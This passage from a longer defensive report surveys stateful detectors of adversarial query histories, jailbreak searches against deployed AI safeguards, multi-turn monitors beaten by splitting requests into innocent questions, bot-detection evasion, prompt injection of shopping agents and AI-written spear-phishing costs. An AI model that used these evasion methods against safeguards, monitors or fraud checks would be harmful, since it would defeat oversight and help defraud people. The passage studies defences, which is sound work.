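Agents could also disguise themselves as ordinary browsers, as Zychlinski suggests. This would make it harder for websites to block unwanted agents, and it conflicts with proposals to make agents identify themselves. Franklin and colleagues point out that such a requirement would make it easier to send agents malicious pages. Changing only the name an agent reports might not hide it for long, because its timing and behaviour could still give it away.

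Even a filter with the right copy of a page may be unable to tell whether the page is malicious. Zychlinski's page asks for a key, but genuine documentation sites often ask programmers for one too, so the filter would also need a record of which sites may receive that key.

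## Detecting the preparation of an attack from query histories

Even when a filter can't identify an attack from the contents of the final email, earlier drafts may reveal it. If the fraudster tests his invoice on an account that uses the same mail filter as the packaging company, the filter's vendor sees every draft, even though the company receives only the final email. A stateful detector could store those drafts and use them to catch the attack while he is still preparing it.

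Checking query histories works best against attacks that need many trials. Suppose an attacker wants to alter a photograph so that an online image classifier mislabels it. If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker has to submit thousands of slightly different copies to learn which changes help. Each copy may look harmless, but few honest customers would send so many.

### Looking for queries that are too close together

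Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for this situation. It handles each new image in four steps:

1. A neural network called an encoder turns the image into a list of 256 numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists.
2. The detector measures the distance from this list to the list for every stored image from the same account, and picks out the 50 nearest.
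3. It averages those 50 distances and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.
4. After a flag, the service bans the account and clears its history.

If E(x) is the list of numbers for image x, and x₁ to x_k are the k nearest stored images, the detector flags x when:

(‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x_k)‖) / k < τ

Here is an invented example with k = 2 and a threshold τ of 1.

| Account | Distances to the stored images | Average of the two nearest | Verdict |
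|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 3.8, 4.6, 6.4 | 4.2 | Pass |
| Attacker | 0.5, 1.0, 5.1 | 0.75 | Flag |

The attacker's third stored image is an unrelated picture he sent to disguise the attack. It doesn't help him, because the detector counts only the nearest images.

Even a slight rotation changes a large share of a picture's pixels, so comparing raw pixels, though simpler, could miss altered copies. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on pairs of images, some unrelated and some consisting of a picture and an altered copy. Storing the encoded lists instead of the pictures also saves space, and the service doesn't have to keep its customers' photographs.

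Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of a large set of ordinary images. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. A service that banned people at the first flag would lose many honest customers, and the researchers accept that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

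They tested the detector on small colour photographs, using two standard attacks and several disguised versions of them. The attacker had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, undisguised | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, undisguised | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
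| NES, disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

These attacks were still possible with the detector in place, but they required many accounts, because the attacker loses one with each detection. The detector caught undisguised attacks about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, since it must store 50 images before it can flag the next one. The best disguise increased the interval to about 138 queries, but the attacker still needed 97 accounts to make one adversarial image. Against a version of the detector that compared raw pixels, 12 accounts would have been enough.

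An attacker could try to stay on one account by waiting for his old queries to expire. If the service kept each query for 100 hours, the best-disguised attack would take more than a year, even if he knew when the detector was about to flag him.

### Comparing queries across accounts

Having to open 97 accounts is a serious obstacle if each one needs its own payment card, but not if accounts are free. Blacklight, a system by Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), therefore compares each image with recent queries from all users. It computes a short code from each strip of neighbouring pixels, using a secret random value, and keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint. It rejects the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any stored image.

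Blacklight rejects individual queries rather than banning accounts, so a false alarm blocks only one of an honest customer's queries, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. Li and colleagues tested it with five attacks on each of four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, though the Boundary attack took between 19 and 48. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-positive rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%.

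In the same experiments, the detector from 2019 flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, because it clears the history after each detection and needs another 50 images before it can flag anything. Attackers who continued from new accounts succeeded against it between 78% and 100% of the time, depending on the attack.

Blacklight also has to clear its records from time to time. An attacker can stop whenever Blacklight rejects a query and resume after the next clearing, but with daily clearing, the fastest attack would take about three years.

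Similarity between queries is a weaker clue outside image recognition. Malware authors can't make the tiny changes to a program that an attacker can make to an image's pixels, because the program still has to run. They might instead add features copied from harmless software. Rashid and Such (2023) found in *MalProtect* that earlier stateful detectors did much worse against these attacks. Their own detector also examines which features recent queries share and how unusual each query is, then combines these clues into one verdict. It reduced successful evasion by more than 80%.

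### Evasion and false alarms

When Blacklight rejects a query, the attacker learns that the query was too similar to an earlier one. He can use these rejections to work out how different his queries need to be, and then keep them just far enough apart. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Query Provenance Analysis* that an adaptive attack based on this idea succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% of the time against PIHA, a similar detector.

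The defender could respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but this would also catch more harmless ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove a limit on what such a detector can achieve. Their result uses these quantities:

- δ is the random change that the attacker makes to an image, and ‖δ‖ is its size.
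- T is the probability that the detector flags the changed image.
- M is the average distance between two harmless images.
- F is the probability that the detector treats two harmless images as similar.
- L and U describe the encoder. The distance between two encoded images is at least L times and at most U times the distance between the images themselves.

The theorem states that:

T ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (U/L) × M / (1 − F))

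*Proof.* The detector flags the changed image only if its encoding is within τ of the original's. Encoded distances are at least L times the real ones, so this requires ‖δ‖ ≤ τ/L. Now take two harmless images. If the distance between them is at most τ/U, the detector treats them as similar, so at least a share 1 − F of harmless pairs must be further apart than τ/U. The average distance M is therefore at least (1 − F) × τ/U, which gives τ ≤ U × M / (1 − F). Substituting this into the condition on ‖δ‖ gives the theorem. ∎

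This limit matters only when the attacker's changes are about as large as the differences between harmless images. Suppose U = L, M = 10 and F = 0.1%, so the right-hand side is the probability that a change is no larger than 10.01. If the attacker's changes are about 1 in size, the limit is close to 100%. If nine in ten are larger than 10.01, the detector can catch at most 10% of all the changes. But large changes make the attacker's search less accurate. When Chen and colleagues disguised an attack with random noise, it succeeded at most 1% of the time.

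Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images and found that catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms. The trade-off got worse when the attacker made larger changes to the images. F is the chance of a false match between two images, but a real detector compares each query with its whole history. If F were one in a million and the detector held 100,000 images, it would wrongly flag nearly 10% of harmless queries, assuming the comparisons are independent.

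A detector can improve the trade-off by using more information than the distance to the nearest query. The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* links each query to the earlier ones it most resembles. An attacker typically tries many variations on one image, picks a better starting point and tries many more, so the linked queries form a branching tree, which harmless queries rarely do. This detector reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 4.08%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

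### Using the order of the answers

Harmless queries can also be nearly identical, such as the thousands of pictures from a security camera pointed at an empty car park. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, separate such pictures from attacks using soft labels, the classifier's confidence scores for each possible label. They expect the scores for camera pictures to vary without a trend. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores for those queries tend to drift as the attacker gets closer to the goal.

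Their detector first groups similar queries, using a looser standard than Blacklight's. Once a group has 15 members, it applies a statistical test to the confidence scores in the order the queries arrived. If successive scores are correlated, it flags the group.

Lee and colleagues compared the two detectors on sequences of 50 images. On large photographs, both detected all 100 attacks. Blacklight also flagged 96 of 100 harmless camera sequences, while the new detector flagged none. When they tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, it raised no false alarms but caught only 41 of the attacks.

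The new detector performed worse when the researchers hid attack queries in a longer stream of photographs. Its false-positive rate averaged 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight. Even 6% would be far too high for most services, but the test was unusually hard because more than a quarter of the harmless images in the stream were camera pictures.

Lee and colleagues also tested against the adaptive attack that had beaten Blacklight. It never succeeded within 50,000 queries, but they used only 20 images from each of two collections. If an attack worked on 10% of images, there would still be about a 12% chance of no successes in 20 images. The test covered only the similarity check, so it's unclear how well the check on confidence scores would work against an attacker trying to hide the drift.

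### Query histories for language models

Automated searches for jailbreaks can also leave long query histories. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed one such search to test the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, reports that finding a working input took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's safeguard and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The safeguards flagged many of these queries, but OpenAI, at least, had exempted the accounts used from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags.

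The queries cost about $330 and $210, which would not deter a serious attacker, but losing accounts might. If a safeguard flagged half of 660,000 queries and the provider banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts. AISI recommends that providers look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because improving a filter that judges each interaction separately may not be enough.

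Keeping a history helps only if the detector looks for the right pattern in it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes a test of a monitor that added up signs of harm over a chat. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 87.89% of these. It flagged 15.1% of the rest, so it was slightly more likely to flag a conversation without a successful jailbreak than one with it. The monitor relied on each message in an attack looking more harmful than ordinary ones, but the attackers had split their requests into polite, innocent-looking questions.

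An attacker can also send such questions from different accounts. For *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector that uses no account information. They trained an encoder to give similar encodings to questions that serve the same harmful purpose, even when their subjects differ. A second encoder helps prevent false alarms about people who merely share an interest. The system identified more than 76% of harmful purposes that were not in its training data, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. Attacks adapted to it still succeeded 18% of the time. Sun and colleagues studied requests split into parts, so their results don't show how well the system would detect repeated trials of one jailbreak. At a false-positive rate of 0.2%, a provider that receives a million harmless requests a day would get 2,000 false alarms a day.

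### Preparation that leaves no queries

None of these detectors can detect trials that an attacker runs on his own copy of the model. If he has no copy, he can practise on a similar model and hope that the finished input transfers, meaning it also works on the target model.

Chen and colleagues measured how often images altered to fool an attacker's practice model also fool the real classifier. They gave the attacker an advantage by training the practice model on the same photographs as the real classifier. They then repeated the test on a classifier hardened by training on altered images made with several other models.

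| Attacker's aim | Success against ordinary classifier | Success against hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, first method | 73.8% | 14.4% |
| Any wrong label, second method | 59.1% | 16.4% |
| One chosen wrong label, second method | 18.8% | 1.0% |

Transfer was much less reliable when the attacker needed a particular wrong label. Hardening the classifier reduced transfer further, and the hardened classifier made about as many mistakes on the altered images as on ordinary ones. However, hardening also raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8% to 14.6%, which many services would find unacceptable.

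These results are for small photographs, and text attacks on AI agents may transfer better. The MemGhost email tool, which refined its attacks only offline, usually succeeded against one popular agent. An agent built from widely available parts is also easy to copy closely.

An attacker who wants to imitate a private model has to query it first, which gives the defender another chance to detect an attack in preparation. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. SEAT can't help if a good enough substitute is already available.

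Some attacks need no search. An attacker who will accept any misclassified photograph can send unrelated pictures until the classifier makes an ordinary mistake. If the classifier is right 92% of the time, this takes about 13 tries on average. A practised fraudster may write a convincing invoice email at the first attempt, leaving no earlier drafts to find.

### Account checks, bans and less informative refusals

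Stateful detection can catch a single-use input if making it takes many related trials against the live system. Examples include an altered image for a private online classifier, malware adjusted against a vendor's cloud scanner, and a jailbreak found by automated search. It will miss a fake invoice that the attacker wrote from experience or tested on a rented copy of the assistant.

If the fraudster tests his drafts on the packaging company's mail filter, the filter's vendor may notice. A detector that needs 50 earlier messages would miss him if he sent only 20, while one that compares pairs of messages could flag his second draft. But honest suppliers also send nearly identical invoices every month, so similarity alone would raise many false alarms. The vendor would do better to look for a new account that sends itself repeated versions of an invoice, especially if the filter has blocked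 some of them.

Account verification strengthens detectors that ban accounts, because it raises the price of each replacement. Detectors that pool everyone's queries depend on it less. An attacker who uses up 97 accounts pays about $10 if they cost ten cents each, and $1,940 if they cost $20. Verification also deters some honest customers, and it's less effective if criminals can buy verified accounts.

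Bans work better if they don't reveal which query caused them. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying each ban until the account reaches one of a series of preset query counts. Their schedule gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, so the best-disguised attack would need about 88 accounts instead of 97, but he learns much less about where the threshold lies.

Refusals can give away information in the same way. A service can use confidence scores internally, as Lee and colleagues do, and show customers only the final label. It can also use the same wording whether the model declined a request or a detector blocked it, so an attacker can't easily tell which one to get past. But an honest customer who receives a vague refusal can't tell what to change either.

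## Bot detection: linking requests that look unrelated

Websites had to deal with attackers who switch accounts long before AI companies did. Many of these attackers use bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Search engines use bots to index pages, but criminals use them to try stolen passwords, block airline seats and inflate advert view counts. Each request can look like an ordinary visit, so defenders try to link requests that come from the same attacker.

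### How a website judges one request

A website, or a bot-detection service working for it, can use four kinds of evidence about a visitor:

- The network address shows roughly where a request came from and who runs that network. A request from a data centre is more suspicious than one from a home connection.
- The browser fingerprint is a list of details about the browser and device, such as the browser version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Each detail may be common, but the combination often isn't.
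- Behaviour includes mouse movements, typing and the time spent on each page.
- A challenge, such as a CAPTCHA, sets a task that people should find easy and programs hard.

A bot operator can get around all of these. Residential proxies route his requests through home internet connections, so they seem to come from ordinary households. Software can imitate mouse movements and change the fingerprint every few requests (fingerprint rotation), and he can pay a service to solve the CAPTCHAs. If he sends 1,000 requests, each from a different address and with a different fingerprint, a limit of ten requests per address or per fingerprint will not stop him.

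### Copied and invented fingerprints

*Him of Many Faces* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compares the fingerprints of attackers and ordinary users in 36 billion requests to 14 commercial websites, including banks, shops and airlines. The security company F5 collected the requests from January to June 2021, and its detection system classified 42.5% of them as bots or fraud.

Of about 1.67 billion distinct fingerprints, 90.3% came only from ordinary users, 8.1% only from attackers and 1.6% from both. Attackers' fingerprints had many more gaps. For example, 86.2% lacked details of the graphics hardware, compared with 1.4% of ordinary ones, because simple scripts don't run the code that collects them. Ordinary users' fingerprints also changed more over time, as people updated their browsers or logged in from other devices. Their median number of fingerprints per account rose from about one to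 more than 1.5 in six months, while the median for attackers stayed close to one.

Crude bots are therefore easy to recognise. But the 1.6% understates how often attackers copy real browsers, because it counts each fingerprint once, however many requests used it. When attackers tried to guess gift-card numbers, most of their requests carried fingerprints copied from ordinary users.

In credential stuffing, an attacker takes usernames and passwords stolen elsewhere and tries them on a new site. Some attackers first used fake accounts of their own to find out how many failed logins the site would allow, sending an average of 46.1 requests with each fingerprint. When they moved on to their victims' accounts, they sent about one request per fingerprint, so counting requests per fingerprint could expose the trial run but not the attack.

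F5's own system supplied the labels, so any bot that deceived it counts as an ordinary user in this study.

### How many bots commercial detectors miss

To measure how many bots a detector misses, researchers need traffic that they know is automated. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from 20 services that advertise realistic visitors. They built a website for the study and gave each service a different web address on it. Nobody else knew these addresses, so the researchers could treat every request to them as coming from a bot.

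The site received 507,080 requests between September and November 2023, and two commercial detectors judged each one. DataDome missed 44.56% of them and BotD missed 52.93%, although their makers advertise accuracies of 99% and 99.5%. (The paper's abstract gives these two results the wrong way round.)

The miss rate depended heavily on the seller. DataDome missed 2.56% of the requests from one large seller and 74.91% of those from another. BotD missed every request from three smaller sellers. Almost all requests from those three reported a PDF-viewing browser plugin, and BotD let through nearly every request that reported one. DataDome's *2025 Global Bot Security Report* (2025) claims that widely used products detected only 6% to 42% of the company's test bots, but DataDome sells a competing product.

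Many of the bots that got through had fingerprints whose details contradicted each other:

- Real iPhones have 12 possible screen resolutions, but the visitors claiming to use iPhones reported 83.
- One seller promised European visitors. Judged by network address, 99.83% of its requests came from time zones found in Europe, but only 56% of the browsers reported such a time zone.
- Requests with the same cookie, an identifier that the site had stored in the browser, reported different types of processor, which can't change on a real device.

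To find such contradictions, Venugopalan and colleagues count how many values of one detail appear alongside each value of another. When a count is implausibly high, such as 83 resolutions for the iPhone, they decide which of the combinations are impossible. Adding the resulting rules raised DataDome's detection rate from 55.44% to 76.88%, and BotD's from 47.07% to 70.86%.

Nearly all of this improvement came from contradictions within a single request. Used alone, the rules that compared requests over time improved each detector by only about one percentage point. A bot can also avoid the cookie check by deleting its cookies. Judging inputs one at a time can therefore work well when each input contains many details that have to agree.

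The rules also flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests from university students, and every test request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest showing these visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them. They acknowledge that a bot operator could defeat the rules by keeping all his details consistent, but expect this to be hard.

In *Etrigan*, an earlier project, Venugopalan, Munir and colleagues altered fingerprints with a method first developed for adversarial images. The altered fingerprints got past BotD every time, though some also contained impossible combinations.

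### What stays the same when fingerprints change

Bot operators can change their fingerprints more easily than their goals. *When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues at Amadeus, describes attacks on airlines that use the company's booking systems. In May 2022, attackers blocked seats on a single flight. The airline let customers hold seats before paying, so the attackers reserved seats for groups of six and booked again as soon as each hold expired. They switched to groups of four when Amadeus limited reservations to four passengers. Amadeus also blocked their fingerprints, but they changed them within 5.3 hours of each new rule, on average.

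Every fraudulent reservation still had to be for the same flight. But honest customers were booking that flight too, so the flight alone wasn't enough to identify which reservations to cancel.

Passenger details provided a better link in two later cases. In October 2024, every reservation in one attack gave the same name for the first passenger, with a different date of birth each time. In December 2024, somebody who seemed to be working by hand used many different network addresses but kept entering the same few names in different orders, with occasional misspellings. This behaviour didn't trigger the usual bot alerts, but Amadeus used the repeated names to block the reservations.

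Amadeus was slower to notice a case of SMS pumping in December 2022. In this fraud, attackers make a company text expensive phone numbers, then collect a share of the fees. In this case, the attackers bought a few airline tickets with stolen cards and repeatedly requested the boarding passes by text message. They used phone numbers in 42 countries and chose residential proxies in the same countries. Messages to Uzbekistan rose about 1,600-fold.

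Amadeus detected the attack only when the total number of these requests reached a general limit. It had not set a limit per booking. Such a limit would probably have exposed the attack much sooner, because all the messages came from a few tickets. The attack ended when Amadeus temporarily removed the text-message option.

### Flagging accounts as a group

Facebook has used a system called SynchroTrap to find accounts that repeatedly do the same things at about the same time. In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) explain that attackers' accounts tend to act together because machines and network addresses cost money, so many accounts have to share them, and because customers who buy fake followers usually want them by a deadline.

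SynchroTrap works in six steps:

1. It separates actions by type, such as logins, photo uploads and page likes, because an attacker may coordinate only one type.
2. It records each action as a user, a time and a constraint, which is something the attacker can't cheaply vary. For logins and photo uploads, the constraint is the network address. For likes, it is the page that the attacker wants to promote.
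3. It treats actions by two accounts as a match if they have the same constraint and happened close together, for example within an hour.
4. It calculates how similar the two accounts' actions were over a longer period, such as a week.
5. It links each pair of accounts whose similarity is above a threshold. Accounts joined by a chain of links form one group, even if those at opposite ends have little in common.
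6. It keeps only groups of more than 200 accounts, because Facebook's security team found that almost all the accounts in such groups were malicious.

If one account performs a actions, another performs b, and m of them match, then:

similarity = m / (a + b − m)

Suppose two accounts each like ten pages in a week, and eight of the pages are the same. Their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. Two ordinary users who also like ten pages each and happen to share one have a similarity of 1/19, or about 0.05. Liking ten pages in a week is unremarkable, so neither account in the first pair would look suspicious on its own.

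In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Security staff inspected samples for each type of action and judged at least 99% of the accounts malicious in every case. For the three types of action that Facebook already had defences for, those defences had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found. Staff inspected only accounts that SynchroTrap had flagged, so the inspection doesn't show how many malicious accounts it missed.

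*EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that groups accounts and can identify those controlled by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, even if they post nothing malicious.

An attacker can try to avoid SynchroTrap by spreading his accounts' actions over more time or more network addresses. Cao and colleagues prove a limit on how many accounts he can use from one address without detection. The limit is the number of ways to choose half of the week's matching periods. With one-hour periods, there are 168 to choose from and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, far too high to restrict anybody. In practice, the attacker's main obstacles are that a slower campaign may miss its deadline and extra addresses cost money.

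### Cloudflare's plan to raise attackers' costs

In August 2026, the internet company Cloudflare announced a bot detector that it says will make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. In *Introducing Adaptive Intelligence*, Pope argues that a determined attacker will eventually get through any fixed defence, because each blocked or accepted request reveals something about it. Cloudflare therefore wants to keep changing the defence so that what attackers learn soon goes out of date.

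At launch, Cloudflare had begun retraining its detection model continuously on live traffic. It also plans to add narrow rules against particular attacks and remove them at random intervals, which should make it harder for attackers to work out why they were blocked. For the same reason, the system will sometimes detect a bot without visibly reacting. Cloudflare runs each new version of the model alongside the old one before relying on it, because customers would rather admit an occasional bot than lose a real visitor.

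Pope says the detector can recognise a new technique the same week it appears. That might be too slow against attackers like those who blocked airline seats, who needed only 5.3 hours to change their fingerprints. The short-lived rules could help if Cloudflare can produce them quickly.

These are Cloudflare's own claims about a product it sells. Pope gives no detection rates or measurements of attackers' costs and cites no independent tests. Researchers could test the claims by buying bot traffic, as Venugopalan and colleagues did, and recording over several months how much of it gets through and whether the sellers raise their prices.

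### An attacker who needs only one success

A single fake like is worth almost nothing, so most bot operators have to produce thousands, and each one gives the defender another chance to find a link. The fraudster who writes to the packaging company needs only one payment. Even if he used an account on a service protected by SynchroTrap, his account would be a group of one, and the system ignores groups of 200 or fewer.

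A defender can sometimes link a much smaller number of events if what they share is unusual enough. Hundreds of honest people may use the same university network, but two invoices from different suppliers that name the same new bank account are suspicious even without other evidence. If the fraudster sent a different email to each of 1,000 companies and used one bank account for all of them, a mail provider serving many of those companies could link the emails, but the packaging company could not, because it receives only one.

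Consistency checks need only one input, so they are more promising against a single-use attack. The false invoice might name a bank in a country where the supplier does no business. But a browser fingerprint can contain more than 30 technical details that have to agree. An invoice has far fewer, and a careful fraudster can check them all. Venugopalan and colleagues also needed half a million bot requests to discover which contradictions to look for.

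Bot detectors often have more time, too. Facebook can cancel fake likes after SynchroTrap finds them, so it loses little by waiting for a weekly analysis. But the packaging company may not get its money back if it discovers the false invoice a week after paying it.

### Signed requests from legitimate bots

Websites also want to admit some bots, such as search engines' crawlers and AI agents working for customers, but they can't rely on the name a bot gives. In the data that Wu and colleagues studied, F5 classified as malicious about 79% of the requests sent under the names of Google's bots, and most of these had the same fingerprints as requests from the real bots.

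Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would let a bot prove who operates it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe a system based on cryptographic signatures:

1. The operator creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a standard web address.
2. The bot uses the private key to sign each request, and states where to find the public key.
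3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

An impostor can copy the bot's name and fingerprint, but can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

In September 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, still had only a working draft of the standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the IETF's working group had aimed to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April. Meunier and Major were still revising their own version in August, before the working group's draft replaced it.

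Some companies are already acting before the standard is final. According to the same blog post, Cloudflare checks these signatures in its firewall and bot-management products. This gives bot operators a reason to start signing their requests, but it doesn't show how many do, or how many websites treat signed requests differently.

A signature gives a bot a stable identity, so a website can keep a record of its past conduct. It doesn't show that the operator is honest, because criminals can create keys too, and a new key has no record. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a format in which operators state their bots' purpose and expected number of requests, but this information is self-reported. Criminals may also steal an honest operator's key. Taylor (2026), who works for the bot-detection company Prosopo, therefore warns against letting signed bots skip other checks.

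Even an honest operator with a secure key can send a harmful request. If hidden text on a web page tricks a customer's AI agent into ordering from a fraudulent seller, the agent will sign that order like any other, and the signature will be valid.

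## Fraud: the cost of one-off attacks and the difficulty of profiting from them

A fraudulent seller who tricks an AI agent into placing an order profits only if the payment reaches him and he can keep it. Banks can't recognise every fraud when it happens, so they also try to make stolen money hard to keep. Attackers' costs help explain why most people never receive an attack written for them alone, but that could change as AI makes such attacks cheaper.

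### Why most people escape targeted attacks

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Herley points out that very few internet users can have an attacker who keeps trying until he breaks into their particular system. The internet had about two billion users when he was writing, so even with two million attackers, there would have been 1,000 users for each. Security engineers have traditionally imagined such a persistent attacker, which is why they thought a system's owner had to block every possible attack, but this model can't describe the internet as a whole.

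Herley divides attacks for profit by how their cost grows. Let C(N) be the cost of attacking N people. For a scalable attack, doubling the number of people adds little to the cost:

C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N)

The cost of a non-scalable attack is proportional to the number of people targeted. An attacker who spends half an hour researching each recipient needs twice as many hours to reach twice as many recipients, whereas sending spam to a second million addresses costs very little after the first million. Herley therefore counts well-researched spear-phishing as non-scalable, along with looking up where somebody went to school to answer a password-reset question.

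Scalable attacks reach almost everybody, but they are easy to notice and attract both defenders and rival criminals. A non-scalable attack can stay hidden, but the attacker loses money on every target who yields nothing, so he has to choose his targets well.

### How selective an attacker has to be

Call a person a profitable target if the attack would work on them and bring in more than it cost. Let d be the share of people who are profitable targets. The attacker can't observe this directly, so he relies on signs such as a person's job or address. Let a be the share of profitable targets who show the signs he is looking for, and b the share of everyone else who shows them. By Bayes' theorem:

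P(profitable | signs) = da / (da + (1 − d)b)

If the attacker needs a success rate of at least T to break even, this probability must be at least T. Rearranging gives:

a / b ≥ T(1 − d) / (d(1 − T))

When T and d are both small, the right-hand side is close to T/d, so the signs must be about T/d times more common among profitable targets than among other people.

Suppose a successful attack brings in $1,000 and one person in 10,000 is a profitable target. If each attempt costs $50, the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, so T = 1/20 and T/d = 500. (Without the approximation, it is 526.)

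Signs that accurate are hard to find. Herley cites mammograms, which detect about 94% of breast cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women. A positive result is therefore only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women, even though doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from.

An attacker who targets only the people who look most promising misses most of the profitable ones. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley considers an attacker who can rank a random profitable target above a random unprofitable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is profitable, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs, the attacker earns the most by attacking about 82% of the profitable targets. If only one person in 100 is profitable, that share falls to about 34%. A tenfold drop in profitable targets therefore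 cuts the number of victims about 24-fold.

The attacker also has difficulty learning the signs of a likely victim. He needs many victims to see what they have in common, but he can't find many until he knows the signs. Defenders with only a handful of known spear-phishing emails have much the same problem.

If an attempt costs five cents instead of $50, the attacker breaks even with one success in 20,000, and T/d = 0.5. Since this is below 1, he doesn't need to choose his targets. If he writes to everybody, he makes an average of ten cents per person and spends five. In this example, any attack that costs less than ten cents per person is worth sending to everyone, even if every message is different.

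### The cost of following up

The five-cent cost has to include everything the attacker does to get the money, and writing the message is often the cheapest part. Suppose one recipient in ten responds, and the attacker spends $10 worth of time on each respondent before he knows whether they will pay. This adds an average of $1 per email, which raises the total cost to $1.05 and T/d to 10.5, so he has to be selective again.

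Herley uses this cost to explain why some scammers tell an absurd story about a Nigerian fortune. Most people delete the email, which saves the scammer from long correspondence with people who would eventually become suspicious. If the story reduced responses from one in ten to one in 1,000 without losing any profitable targets, follow-up would cost one cent per email. T/d would fall to 0.6, and the scammer could write to everybody.

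As a defence, Herley proposes creating phantom targets, such as fake bank accounts and people who answer scam emails with no intention of paying. If decoys doubled the number of responses in the $10 example, they would add another $1 to the cost of each email. An AI system that could conduct the correspondence cheaply would lower that cost.

### What AI-written spear-phishing costs and achieves

A personalized email now costs about five cents, as in the example. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searches the web for information about a person and writes them an email. They tested it on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and didn't know the study was about phishing.

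The researchers divided them at random into four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email:

- The control group received an ordinary spam email, and 12% clicked.
- The second group received an email by human experts about research jobs, and 54% clicked.
- The third group received emails that the AI tool had researched and written without help, and 54% clicked.
- The fourth group received emails from the same tool after a person had checked them and corrected some, and 56% clicked.

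The AI models cost about four cents per email. Sending each email added roughly another cent, because spam filters start to block a web domain that sends too many emails, and the attacker then has to buy a new one. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person.

With about 25 people in each group, one click changes the result by four percentage points. The human experts also wrote one email for their whole group, so the equal scores don't show that AI can match a person who researches each target. Participants had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made them easier to find online. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates for 101 participants, so it shouldn't be counted as a second experiment.

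A much larger test produced lower rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. Starting with only an email address, their system read the first five search results, wrote a profile of the person and composed an email, using AI models that ran on the researchers' own computers. Each email cost less than three cents. For comparison, an experienced security researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

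The table shows an attacker's estimated cost per click. This includes one cent to send each email and the writer's time at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues use for a low-paid attacker.

| Email | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by hand | $0.01 | 4.1% | $0.24 |
| Personal, written by AI | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 |
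| Personal, written by hand | $0.65 | 24.2% | $2.68 |

Generic phishing still costs the least per click, so an attacker with an unlimited supply of addresses may have little reason to personalise. An attacker targeting a particular company has a limited list of employees, and the AI-written emails would get more than twice as many clicks from that list as generic ones. If a click is worth more than about $4.30 to him, he would make more per employee by writing the emails by hand, if he has the time.

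Click rates could be higher or lower elsewhere. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. It had also let the emails bypass its spam filter, though this may have made little difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. Most of the emails were about university business such as conferences and seminars, so the results may not apply to companies.

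People with the most material online were significantly less likely to click on the AI's emails than people with less. Czybik and colleagues found that with a longer profile, the AI model tended to paraphrase and drift from the details, which made the email less specific.

### Clicks, intentions and losses

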